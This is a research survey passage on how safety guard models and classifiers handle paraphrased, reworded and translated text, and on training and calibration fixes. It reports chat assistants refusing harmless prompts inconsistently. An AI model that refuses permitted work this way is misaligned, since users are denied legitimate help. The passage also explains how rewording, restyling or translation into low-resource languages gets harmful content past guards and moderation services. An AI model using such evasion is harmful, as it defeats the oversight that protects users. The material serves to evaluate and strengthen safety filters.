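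The size of the tradeoff varied considerably. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, SAFER cut synonym success on BERT from 27% to 4% and raised antonym success only from 70% to 72%. Tests that added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms showed no significant tradeoff on MNLI, but they did show one on QQP, a collection of Quora question pairs labeled as duplicates or not. A milder training method called A2T reduced synonym success on BERT from 37% to 22% on MNLI without raising antonym success, and on QQP it reduced both. The A2T figures seem to come from single training runs, so small differences may be chance, but they suggest that a model can gain some resistance to synonyms with little or no loss of sensitivity to antonyms.

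Most of the excess invariance existed before any training against synonyms. Antonym attacks succeeded on more than half of the MNLI pairs against ordinary BERT, and SAFER raised that rate by about six percentage points. Even if the search for irrelevant antonyms inflates the BERT figure, fixing SAFER alone would leave most of the excess invariance in place.

### Pulling synonyms closer and pushing antonyms away

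Balanced Adversarial Training is designed to correct both failures at once. It creates a synonym version *x_f* and an antonym version *x_o* of each training example *x*. The classifier turns each text into a list of numbers before classifying it, and *d* is the distance between two such lists, from 0 to 1. Training reduces *d* between *x* and *x_f* and increases it between *x* and *x_o*. This is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a model on which examples should be close together and which far apart.

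The method adds a penalty to the usual one for wrong answers. In the pairwise version, the added penalty is

α *d*(*x*, *x_f*) + β max(0, *m* − *d*(*x*, *x_o*)).

The first term grows as the synonym version moves away from the original. The second grows as the antonym version comes closer than the margin *m*. The weights α and β set the importance of each. The triplet version compares the two distances directly:

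λ max(0, *d*(*x*, *x_f*) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x_o*)).

This penalty is zero once the antonym version is at least *m* farther from the original than the synonym version is. For example, with *m* = 1 and λ = 1, a synonym version at distance 0.1 and an antonym version at 0.3 give a penalty of 0.8. The best results came from margins close to 1. When *m* is exactly 1, no distance can exceed the margin, so the triplet penalty equals the pairwise penalty with equal weights. That would explain why the two penalties perform so similarly.

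The table gives the share of synonym attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of antonym attacks.

| | Ordinary training | A2T | SAFER | Balanced, triplet version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on MNLI | 37% / 57% | 22% / 57% | 11% / 63% | 26% / 34% |
| RoBERTa on MNLI | 31% / 56% | 20% / 57% | 10% / 67% | 28% / 33% |
| BERT on QQP | 21% / 45% | 15% / 36% | 5% / 50% | 16% / 16% |
| RoBERTa on QQP | 19% / 41% | 13% / 42% | 5% / 46% | 17% / 13% |

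Balanced training beat ordinary training on both measures in all four cases. The gain against antonym attacks was large, but the gain against synonym attacks was modest, at only about three points for RoBERTa on MNLI. BERT's accuracy on unedited MNLI pairs also rose, from 84.0% to 84.7%. However, balanced training was much less resistant to synonym attacks than SAFER. Raising the weight on synonyms made antonym attacks succeed more often, and raising the weight on antonyms made synonym attacks succeed slightly more often, so the tradeoff remained despite the overall improvement.

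The test favours the method because it draws its antonyms from the same source as the training, WordNet, a database of relations between words. It also counts every unchanged answer as a failure, even when the answer should stay the same, as in the weather example. A classifier that had learned to react to every listed antonym would therefore score well. The trained classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs limits how much it can have learned to do this, but the experiment doesn't test whether it correctly keeps its answer when an antonym swap leaves the label unchanged.

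### What happened with toxic comments

Chen and colleagues also tried detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages, the task closest to a safety filter, and made obstinate examples by adding or removing toxic words. They report that adding toxic words succeeded almost 100% of the time, so they saw no interesting tradeoff to explore and dropped the task from their main results.

If success means the same here as in their other antonym tests, their program could add toxic words to nearly any harmless comment and the classifier would still label it harmless. This would be extreme excess invariance. SAFER could not then make it worse, which fits their reason for stopping.

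This result is odd for a toxicity classifier, since the usual complaint about filters is that they overreact to alarming words. The paper reports it in one sentence, without giving examples or saying which words the program added. People might not have judged all the edited comments toxic, and a program that can try many words needs only one that the classifier misses. "Success" may also have loosely meant that the added words changed the verdict, in which case the classifier was working correctly. The result is a reason to test toxicity filters for excess invariance, but it is too little evidence to show how common the problem is.

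Automatic edits cause similar trouble in research on disguised toxic comments. *TaeBench* checked about 940,000 comments from more than 20 attack methods. The comments were supposed to stay toxic and natural while fooling a classifier, but many were invalid, and *TaeBench* kept 264,000, or about 28%.

### Edits written by people

An older approach has people write the label-changing edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative and vice versa, changing no more than necessary. A worker might change "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes. The researchers then trained classifiers on the original and edited reviews together, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation.

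Having workers edit reviews to reverse their opinions breaks misleading links between topic and label. In the original reviews, "horror" goes with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to remove either word, so when the original and edited reviews are combined, each word appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews. A classifier trained on both sets therefore has to rely on other features. The same kind of editing could help a safety filter that has learned to treat every question about break-ins as harmful.

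| Training reviews | BERT on original reviews | BERT on edited reviews | Simple word-based classifier on original reviews | Simple word-based classifier on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 83.7% | 87.3% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use equal numbers of reviews. When edited reviews replaced half the originals, BERT's score fell 1.7 points on ordinary reviews and rose 9 points on edited ones. The simple classifier's score fell 1.4 points on ordinary reviews and rose 33 points on edited ones.

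In a second experiment, workers edited the premises and hypotheses of SNLI pairs so that the correct label changed. Training on more ordinary pairs was a poor substitute for training on these edited pairs. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs got 54.3% of the pairs with edited premises right, while BERT trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs got 64.6%. However, the model trained on the larger set was far more accurate on ordinary pairs, at 90.4% against 73.5%.

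The classifiers may have just learned to recognise the workers' editing style, since BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But training on both original and edited reviews also improved BERT's accuracy on product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, which those workers hadn't edited. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test whether the classifiers give the same answer for a reworded review, so the experiment shows that sensitivity improved but not how invariance changed.

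*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used similar edits for testing. A contrast set consists of small edits to one test example, usually chosen to change its label. The paper's measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which a model labels the original and every edit correctly. Like scoring matched pairs, this is stricter than accuracy on single examples.

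On IMDb, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on original reviews to 84.2% on edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. On DROP, whose questions require arithmetic or sorting facts in a passage, another model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on edited ones, with a consistency of 39.0%. The edited IMDb reviews were about as easy for people as the originals, since the researchers themselves scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits.

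They called adversarial examples, meaning the sensitivity-based kind, "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They also argued that automating contrast sets is very hard, because a program that reliably knows which edits change the label can usually do the task already. This argument is close to the earlier proof that a perfect distance measure would amount to a perfect classifier. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks where a crude rule about antonyms is often right. No such rule is obvious for a safety filter, because the word that makes a request harmful is seldom an antonym of the word it replaces, as when "neighbour's" replaces "own".

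Writing the edits by hand is practical for a test. Gardner and colleagues usually needed one to three minutes per edit, or about a week of one person's work for 1,000 examples. A training set for a guard model may need far more examples, and HaloGuard's developers produced matched pairs on a large scale, as a later chapter describes. Even a good set of edits can't show that a classifier is free of errors, because nobody can write every edit that changes a label.

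### Contrastive training for guard models

Guard models now use contrastive learning too. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained one to recognise the same safety problem, such as a plan to leak private data, whether it appears in a user's request, a conversation or the record of an AI agent's actions. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as conversations and as records of one or several agents. Training pulls together the model's representations of versions that share both a case and a label, and pushes apart those that differ in either.

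Further training that included contrastive learning raised the smallest Qwen3Guard model's average F1 from 23.6 to 68.7 on three benchmarks with agent records or safety policies unlike those in its training data. On standard tests of prompts and answers, its F1 changed by only 0.35 points on average. Removing contrastive learning lowered the average on the three benchmarks by 20.5 points.

The 20.5-point figure probably overstates what contrastive learning adds by itself. Training also penalises the model for being more or less confident than its results on other versions of the case justify. Removing both this penalty and contrastive learning lowered F1 by 12.97 points, less than removing contrastive learning alone. Without the penalty, contrastive learning raised F1 by about 13.5 points, which is still substantial, but part of the 20.5 points seems to come from the penalty working badly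 without contrastive learning.

The experiment measures whether a guard gives correct verdicts in unfamiliar formats, but not how its verdicts respond to small edits that turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so it doesn't directly test the tradeoff between invariance and sensitivity. Pham and colleagues also tried a simpler method that only pulls together the predictions for different versions of a case, without pushing any predictions apart. Its average F1 was 68.4, almost the same as the full model's. A triplet loss like the one in Balanced Adversarial Training scored 69.1. On these benchmarks, most of the gain seems to come from treating different formats alike, while pushing harmful and harmless cases apart seems to add little to the scores.

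## Guard models judging paraphrased text

Language models can now easily paraphrase whole texts, which tests invariance better than swapping single words. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase online comments and compared the verdicts of four commercial moderation services on both versions. Three of the services changed most of their unsafe verdicts to safe after paraphrasing. On a set of political Reddit comments, OpenAI's service kept only 35% of its unsafe verdicts.

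Some of the new verdicts were right, because GPT-3.5 had changed the meaning of comments it was only supposed to reword. The researchers checked the paraphrases of 300 harmful comments by hand and found that 35, or about 12%, had become harmless. That is too few to explain most of the flips, but it means a flip rate measured on machine-made paraphrases is not the same as an error rate.

### Six guards and their flip rates

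Pinneri and Louizos ran a similar test on guard models that judge an AI system's answers. They used small and large versions of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset for studying hate speech that avoids openly hateful words. Qwen 1.5, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, answered the prompts, paraphrased its own answers and discarded the paraphrases it judged to differ in meaning.

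Each guard scores an answer from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), and the verdict changes at 0.5. The original answers are grouped into three bands by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). The flip rate is the share of original answers in a band for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
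|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips are expected in the ambiguous band, where a small change in score can cross the threshold. They are more surprising in the outer bands, where between 36% and 75% of the confidently unsafe answers flipped, but fewer than 1% of the confidently safe ones did. If the guards' original verdicts were correct, rewording often gets a harmful answer past the guard but almost never causes a false alarm on a harmless one.

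These rates count an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so a rate of about half doesn't mean that half of all paraphrases get through. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would count as flipped 65% of the time. This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying until one version passes, but it exaggerates what an ordinary user would see. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) counted individual verdicts instead and found that rewording a user's English request barely changed the verdicts of general-purpose models that check an agent's actions.

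The paper doesn't report how many answers each band holds, but the bands must be very unequal. A flip rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers, so Granite Guardian 8B's confidently safe band holds at least that many. The confidently unsafe bands look much smaller. Their flip rates match fractions of small numbers, such as 35.7% (5 of 14) and 53.1% (17 of 32), though larger groups could give the same percentages. With 14 answers, two more or fewer flips would change the rate by 14 points.

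Unequal bands could also produce part of the asymmetry. If a guard rates nearly every answer as safe, some of its rare low scores will be mistakes caused by the particular wording. A paraphrase then tends to raise the score, and the flip corrects an error. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the flip rates can't separate such corrections from cases where paraphrasing got a harmful answer rated as safe.

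### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

To check the small model's judgement, Pinneri and Louizos tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a pair as equivalent if its rating was at least 4. Only 64% of the pairs the model accepted met that standard. Requiring the model's confidence to be at least 0.98 raised this to 92%, but the model then missed over 93% of the equivalent pairs. Pinneri and Louizos describe the confidence requirement as optional, so it isn't clear how strict the filter was in the main experiment.

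The 64% figure is probably too pessimistic for this use. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most of the candidates in the experiment came from a model instructed to preserve the meaning, so the filter probably had fewer bad candidates to wrongly accept.

Even so, some of the paper's own examples change the meaning. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. In another, the original says that people with mental disabilities should be kept apart from society, and the paraphrase recommends this partly for their own protection. Llama Guard 8B scored the original 0.26 and the paraphrase 0.87. Most readers would still object to the paraphrase, but it is milder, and a policy could treat the two differently.

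### Training a guard to agree with itself

The remedy that Pinneri and Louizos propose needs no human labels. They choose groups of paraphrases according to how much the guard's scores vary within each group. In training, the guard scores every paraphrase in a group, and the program combines those scores into one target for the whole group. If *pᵢ* is the score of paraphrase *i*, *n* is the number of paraphrases and *t* is the target, the training penalty is

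(1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *t*|.

The penalty is the average distance between the scores and the target. The program adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the penalty, then computes new targets from the new scores. The penalty doesn't measure whether a verdict is correct, so a guard that scored every text 0.98 would have a penalty of zero.

The choice of training target therefore matters. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.55, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to call all five safe, even though it had flagged three of them. Training towards the median, 0.40, would teach it to flag all five.

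The third option, the skew-aware target, depends on how the scores are spread. It first converts each score *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. It then compares the distances from the median to the upper and lower quartiles:

- If a few high scores stretch the upper side, the target is low, for instance the 25th percentile.
- If a few low scores stretch the lower side, the target is high, for instance the 75th percentile.
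- If the spread is roughly even, the target is slightly below the middle, for instance the 40th percentile.

In the example, the two high scores stretch the upper side of the distribution, so the target is 0.30. The paper calls this approach conservative, but the second rule works in the opposite direction. If a guard scores one of a harmful answer's five versions as harmful and the other four as safe, the rule treats the one correct score as the outlier and trains the guard to raise it. The method trains the guard to match the majority of its own scores, so it helps when the majority is right.

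The first chapter described training towards the mean as robust only "in a trivial sense". It reduced flips in the ambiguous band to an average of 14% for the larger guards and 3% for the smaller ones, compared with about 30% for both with the skew-aware target. But for some guards, no answers remained in the confidently unsafe band. Training towards either the mean or the median lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers with human safety labels.

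### What the skew-aware target changed

With the skew-aware target, accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards. The paper reports an average gain of about 2.5% relative to each guard's earlier accuracy, which is 1.6 percentage points. It also reports a 58% fall in flips, calculated from the unweighted average of the three bands' flip rates. The few confidently unsafe answers therefore get the same total weight as the far more numerous confidently safe ones.

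The measure can also change when no verdict does, as the paper's temperature scaling experiment shows. Temperature scaling divides every score's log-odds by the same number. This can raise a score from 0.10 to 0.40 but can never move it across 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. Yet it cut the small ShieldGemma's average flip rate from 35% to 1%, only because answers had moved from one band to another.

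An analysis in an appendix avoids this problem by splitting the answers only at 0.5. Each cell in the table gives the figure before training, followed by the figure after training.

| Guard | Flips among answers judged unsafe | Flips among answers judged safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
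| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

On this split, the average flip rate among answers judged unsafe fell from 68% to 45%, a smaller improvement than 58%. The rate among answers judged safe rose for five of the six guards, from an average of 1.6% to 2.6%. That rise could outweigh the improvement because there are many more safe verdicts. Suppose a guard judged 40 answers unsafe and 2,000 safe. At the average rates, flips among the unsafe answers would fall from 27 to 18, but flips among the safe ones would rise from 32 to 52. Without the real group sizes, we can't tell whether the total number of flips rose or fell.

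The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret. Pinneri and Louizos argue that they reflect a change in what the guard has learned, since temperature scaling can't change any verdict. But moving the threshold can, and training towards the skew-aware target could have a similar effect, because that target is often lower than the mean or median. In one of the paper's examples, Llama Guard's score for a disparaging remark about women and computer science fell from 0.94 to 0.44, which changed the verdict from safe to unsafe. If the guards had been missing harmful answers, a general shift towards "unsafe" would raise accuracy without improving their grasp of meaning. Comparing the trained guard with the original at a retuned threshold would settle the question, but the paper doesn't do this. Even with these gains, both ShieldGemma models have accuracy slightly below the 50% expected from random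 guessing.

The paper presents better calibration as a side benefit. A guard is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. But it widened the gap for the Granite Guardian models, which had started with the smallest gaps, from 0.05 to 0.09 in the small version and from 0.09 to 0.13 in the large one.

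### Pirates and lawyers

A guard trained on one model's paraphrases might have learned to ignore only that model's style. Pinneri and Louizos therefore tested the guards on four styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains extend to these styles.

The flip rate for confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards, most sharply for the small Llama Guard, from 85% to 27%. But the rate for confidently safe answers rose for three of the six: from 6.5% to 10.0% for the large Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the small Llama Guard, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the large Granite Guardian. It fell for the other three, including the small Granite Guardian, from 49% to 30%.

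Before training, between 6% and 49% of answers confidently judged safe flipped to unsafe in at least one of the new styles, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. These flips would mostly be false alarms if the original verdicts were right and the restyling kept the meaning, but it didn't always do so. One Shakespearean version turned a demand to exclude people into a question about whether to exclude them.

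Smaller differences in score don't guarantee matching verdicts. In one example, the large Llama Guard gave 0.21 to a statement that the Mexican flag should not be displayed in the United States, and 0.85 to a paraphrase of it in pirate speak. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap had shrunk from 0.64 to 0.12, but the two versions still received opposite verdicts, and each verdict had flipped.

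### Only half of the tradeoff

None of these tests includes small edits that change the true label. Training pulls paraphrases together but, unlike the contrastive method of Chen and colleagues, doesn't push a text away from its antonym version. A guard trained this way could stop distinguishing "own" from "neighbour's" and still have a low flip rate. Accuracy on BeaverTails gives some protection against that, because a guard that couldn't distinguish answers at all would score badly there. But ordinary test answers seldom come in pairs that differ by one decisive word.

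*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests both invariance and sensitivity in language models that judge whether an AI agent's actions break a written policy. The researchers edited the policy instead of the text being judged. Some edits only reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that the meaning hadn't changed. Others replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. A judge that ignored the policy would pass the rewording test perfectly but fail the replacement test.

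The four main judges responded to the real changes. Moving from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But rewording alone also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. Between 18% and 43% of flips were on clear-cut cases under policies with the same meaning, where no verdict should have changed. A comparable test for guard models would pair paraphrases of each answer with edits that make the answer harmful or harmless, and report both results.

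### Using paraphrases to set the threshold

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, presented at ICML 2026) uses paraphrases to choose a guard's threshold instead of retraining the guard. It tests Granite Guardian, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. At their default thresholds, the guards flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. They would presumably flag a smaller share of everyday questions.

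The method is based on a permutation test. For example, a question about getting into one's own locked car might have nine harmless paraphrases. If the original is no more likely than any paraphrase to get a particular score, an assumption called exchangeability, then it is equally likely to hold any of the ten places when the guard ranks them all by how harmful they seem, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of coming first.

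With *m* paraphrases, the test computes

*p* = (1 + the number of paraphrases scoring at least as high as the original) / (*m* + 1).

A prompt that scores higher than all nine paraphrases has *p* = 0.1. A rule that flags only such prompts will flag at most 10% of harmless ones, however inaccurate the guard is. The highest paraphrase score is effectively the threshold for that prompt. Punjabi calls this method Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration and also offers a version meant to be easier to deploy.

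Calibration brought false positive rates on harmless prompts to 11–23%, a reduction of up to 7.7-fold for the guards that had flagged most of those prompts. But detection on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%, and four of the five guards caught only 10–14%. Those four flagged harmful requests about as rarely as harmless ones, although the two rates come from different collections of prompts.

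Calibration changes only the threshold, not the guards' scores, so it exchanges one error for another. A threshold that varies from prompt to prompt can in principle do better than a fixed one, but here it may discard useful information. If the method compares a harmful request with its own paraphrases, the paraphrases are harmful too. An ideal guard would give all ten versions of the question about the neighbour's car the same high score, so the original would be no more likely than the others to rank first, and the test would rarely flag it. On this reasoning, low detection can be a sign of invariance, and Llama Guard 4's 42% may mean that it reacts to the particular wording of the original requests. Punjabi does propose the method as a way to tell which guards have learned to ignore paraphrasing.

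The audit also provides evidence against the guarantee's assumption that originals and paraphrases are exchangeable. If they were, every rank would be equally common for any guard, apart from ties, but the ranks were clearly uneven for all five guards. This may be because the people who built these collections chose prompts for their alarming wording, which a paraphrase tends to soften.

The same tradeoff occurs with ordinary calibration. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for classifiers that screen emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false positives fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. This tradeoff is much better than the one for Punjabi's guards, presumably because Claude's scores already separated the two kinds of email well.

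Such guarantees also depend on where the harmless examples come from. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a test of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, with thresholds set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts but not on prompts from real users. Removing real prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations transferred better to another, though still imperfectly.

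### Contradictory refusals by chat assistants

Chat assistants can be inconsistent in the same way when they decide for themselves what to refuse. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) call it "semantic confusion" when a model rejects a prompt but accepts another with the same intent. To measure it, they built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from existing tests of needless refusal and generated five paraphrases of each. Automatic checks kept a paraphrase if it was close enough to the original in meaning, different enough in spelling, and rated neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe by three other classifiers. The similarity threshold was only 0.60, where 1 means identical, so some paraphrases may have changed the request.

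The main results cover nine chat assistants, so they provide little evidence about separate safety classifiers. For each prompt that an assistant refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They computed a confusion score from differences in how the model represents the words, the probability it assigns them and its uncertainty about the text as a whole. The "confusion rate" is the share of refusals that score at least 0.75.

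| Assistant | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, but their confusion rates differed a hundredfold. Anonto and colleagues take this to mean that Qwen is more consistent about which prompts it refuses. The underlying scores differ much less, averaging 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. The gap in confusion rates is so large because the cutoff of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen's.

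A higher score also probably doesn't mean a worse contradiction. The score rises as the model's internal representations of the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours become less alike, and the neighbours don't have to be paraphrases of the same original. A count of the groups in which an assistant accepted some paraphrases and refused others would be easier to interpret.

The researchers also tried two small prompt classifiers at their default thresholds. SafeUnlearn rejected 97% of the harmless prompts, and a hate speech detector rejected 2.4%. Both had a confusion rate of 100%, but the cutoff this time was 0.60, far below their average scores of about 0.74, so nearly any refusal would count.

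## Guard models judging requests in other languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a request but keeps what the person is asking for, so it is a harder test of invariance than paraphrasing. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that this raised the rate at which prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Guard models have since added many languages. According to their developers, PolyGuard covers 17 and Qwen3Guard covers 119, but both rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data.

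Yong and colleagues translated the harmful text itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a benchmark called LinguaGuardBench to test a narrower question, whether a guard's verdict on an AI agent's action changes with the language of the user's request, which the guard reads as background. The verdict shouldn't change, because paying a bill is no more dangerous when the user asks for it in Turkish.

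### Translating only the request

The benchmark reuses 1,220 agent steps from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 868 as safe and 352 as unsafe. A step is one use of a tool, such as sending an email or making a payment. The steps come from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. At each step, the guard receives the user's request, the agent's previous actions and its proposed next action.

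Guards that only recognise harmful text do badly at judging agent steps. Mou and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard caught 1.7% of the unsafe steps, though its accuracy was 71% because most steps are safe. Their TS-Guard, which they trained for this task, caught 89%.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the 58 different user requests behind these steps into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, which range from data-rich to low-resource. They kept the actions, the agents' histories and the labels byte-for-byte identical. If the translations are faithful, any systematic change in the verdicts comes from the language of the request.

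Two language models checked each translation, and a person read all the German, French and Turkish ones. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so for those languages the team relied on the two models and on translations back into English. This process caught an Amharic version that had turned "both lunch and dinner" into "lunch or dinner", but it may have missed subtler changes.

### Subtracting a guard's own noise

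A guard can give two different verdicts on the same input, even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its highest-scoring next token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks.

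In this study, the flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the guard's verdict on the same step with the original English request. To find out how many verdicts would flip without translation, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a placebo that adds a space to the end of the request and reduces double spaces to single ones. They also ran every cloud-hosted guard three times. The placebo-adjusted flip rate is the flip rate under translation minus the rate under the placebo.

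Subtracting the placebo rate can reverse the ranking of two models. With Turkish requests, the large model GLM 5.2 changed 6.5% of its verdicts, while Safiron, a small guard built for agents, changed 3.6%. The placebo alone changed 6.1% of GLM's verdicts and 0.4% of Safiron's, so Turkish added 0.4 percentage points for GLM and 3.2 for Safiron.

The adjusted rate measures the verdict changes that translation adds, not the guard's overall consistency. The placebo changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Subtracting those changes makes sense in a study of language, but they are still failures of invariance, as when a guard blocks a user's payment because of a stray space.

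### Which guards changed their verdicts

The paper averages over several overlapping groups of guards. Its headline figures cover nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Five are general-purpose models instructed to act as guards, and four are guards built for agents (TS-Guard, ShieldAgent, Safiron and AgentDoG). The table gives the mean placebo-adjusted flip rate in percentage points.

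| Group | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine guards below 13B | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| The five general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The four built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Open models of 12–30B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

(Another passage gives lower averages for "six guards below 13B", which match the five general-purpose models plus TS-Guard. The last row averages four models for the first three languages but only two for Swahili and Amharic.)

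Flips became more common as the languages became rarer, but a few guards account for much of the increase. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the five general-purpose models, went from slightly below its placebo rate in French to 7.3 points above it in Amharic. The average for the other four rose only from about 1.0 to 1.9 points above placebo. Amharic is the only language of the five that doesn't use the Latin alphabet, so the unfamiliar script may explain part of its effect.

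The guards built for agents were the least stable, probably because their developers trained and tested them in English. HaloGuard's developers balanced their training data by language, as a later chapter describes. A changed verdict can be an improvement. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, more than any other guard. But it flagged 44% of safe steps in English and fewer in every other language, without a significant loss of recall (the share of unsafe steps it catches). Its error rates are only a rough guide, because it judges the whole record up to the current step while the labels apply to single steps.

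The type of error tended to vary with the guard's size. Most guards of 12–30 billion parameters blocked more safe steps. Nemotron 3.5 30B's false positive rate rose by 4.7 points in German and 5.0 in Amharic, though Qwen 3.8 27B's fell by up to a point. Only guards below 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. Nemotron Nano 9B's recall fell by 3.1 to 7.4 points, depending on the language.

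Size may not be why some guards lost recall in other languages, because recall in English predicts the loss at least as well. The small guards that lost recall caught between 41% and 86% of unsafe steps in English. Two other small guards, Qwen 3.5 4B and AgentDoG, caught 99% and 100%, and neither lost any recall in any language. Every guard of 12 billion parameters or more caught at least 90% in English, and several caught every unsafe step while also flagging about a third of the safe ones. Guards that flag so readily may score most unsafe steps well above the threshold, so a small drop in score wouldn't let those steps through.

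The error rates of the frontier guards, the large commercial models in the study, hardly changed in other languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant change in either error rate, and GLM 5.2's only significant change was a 1.1-point drop in its false positive rate in French. But the researchers tested only Gemini in Swahili and Amharic, so the study doesn't show whether the other two are stable in rarer languages.

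### A few requests cause many of the flips

The flips are spread unevenly across requests, which the averages don't show. A request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris accounts for 26 of the 1,220 steps. TS-Guard blocked 12% of those steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish, which produced almost a fifth of its Turkish flips. Several guards also had trouble with long requests that list multiple tasks in order. For one of these, switching from English to Swahili lowered the share of steps TS-Guard blocked from 92% to 33%.

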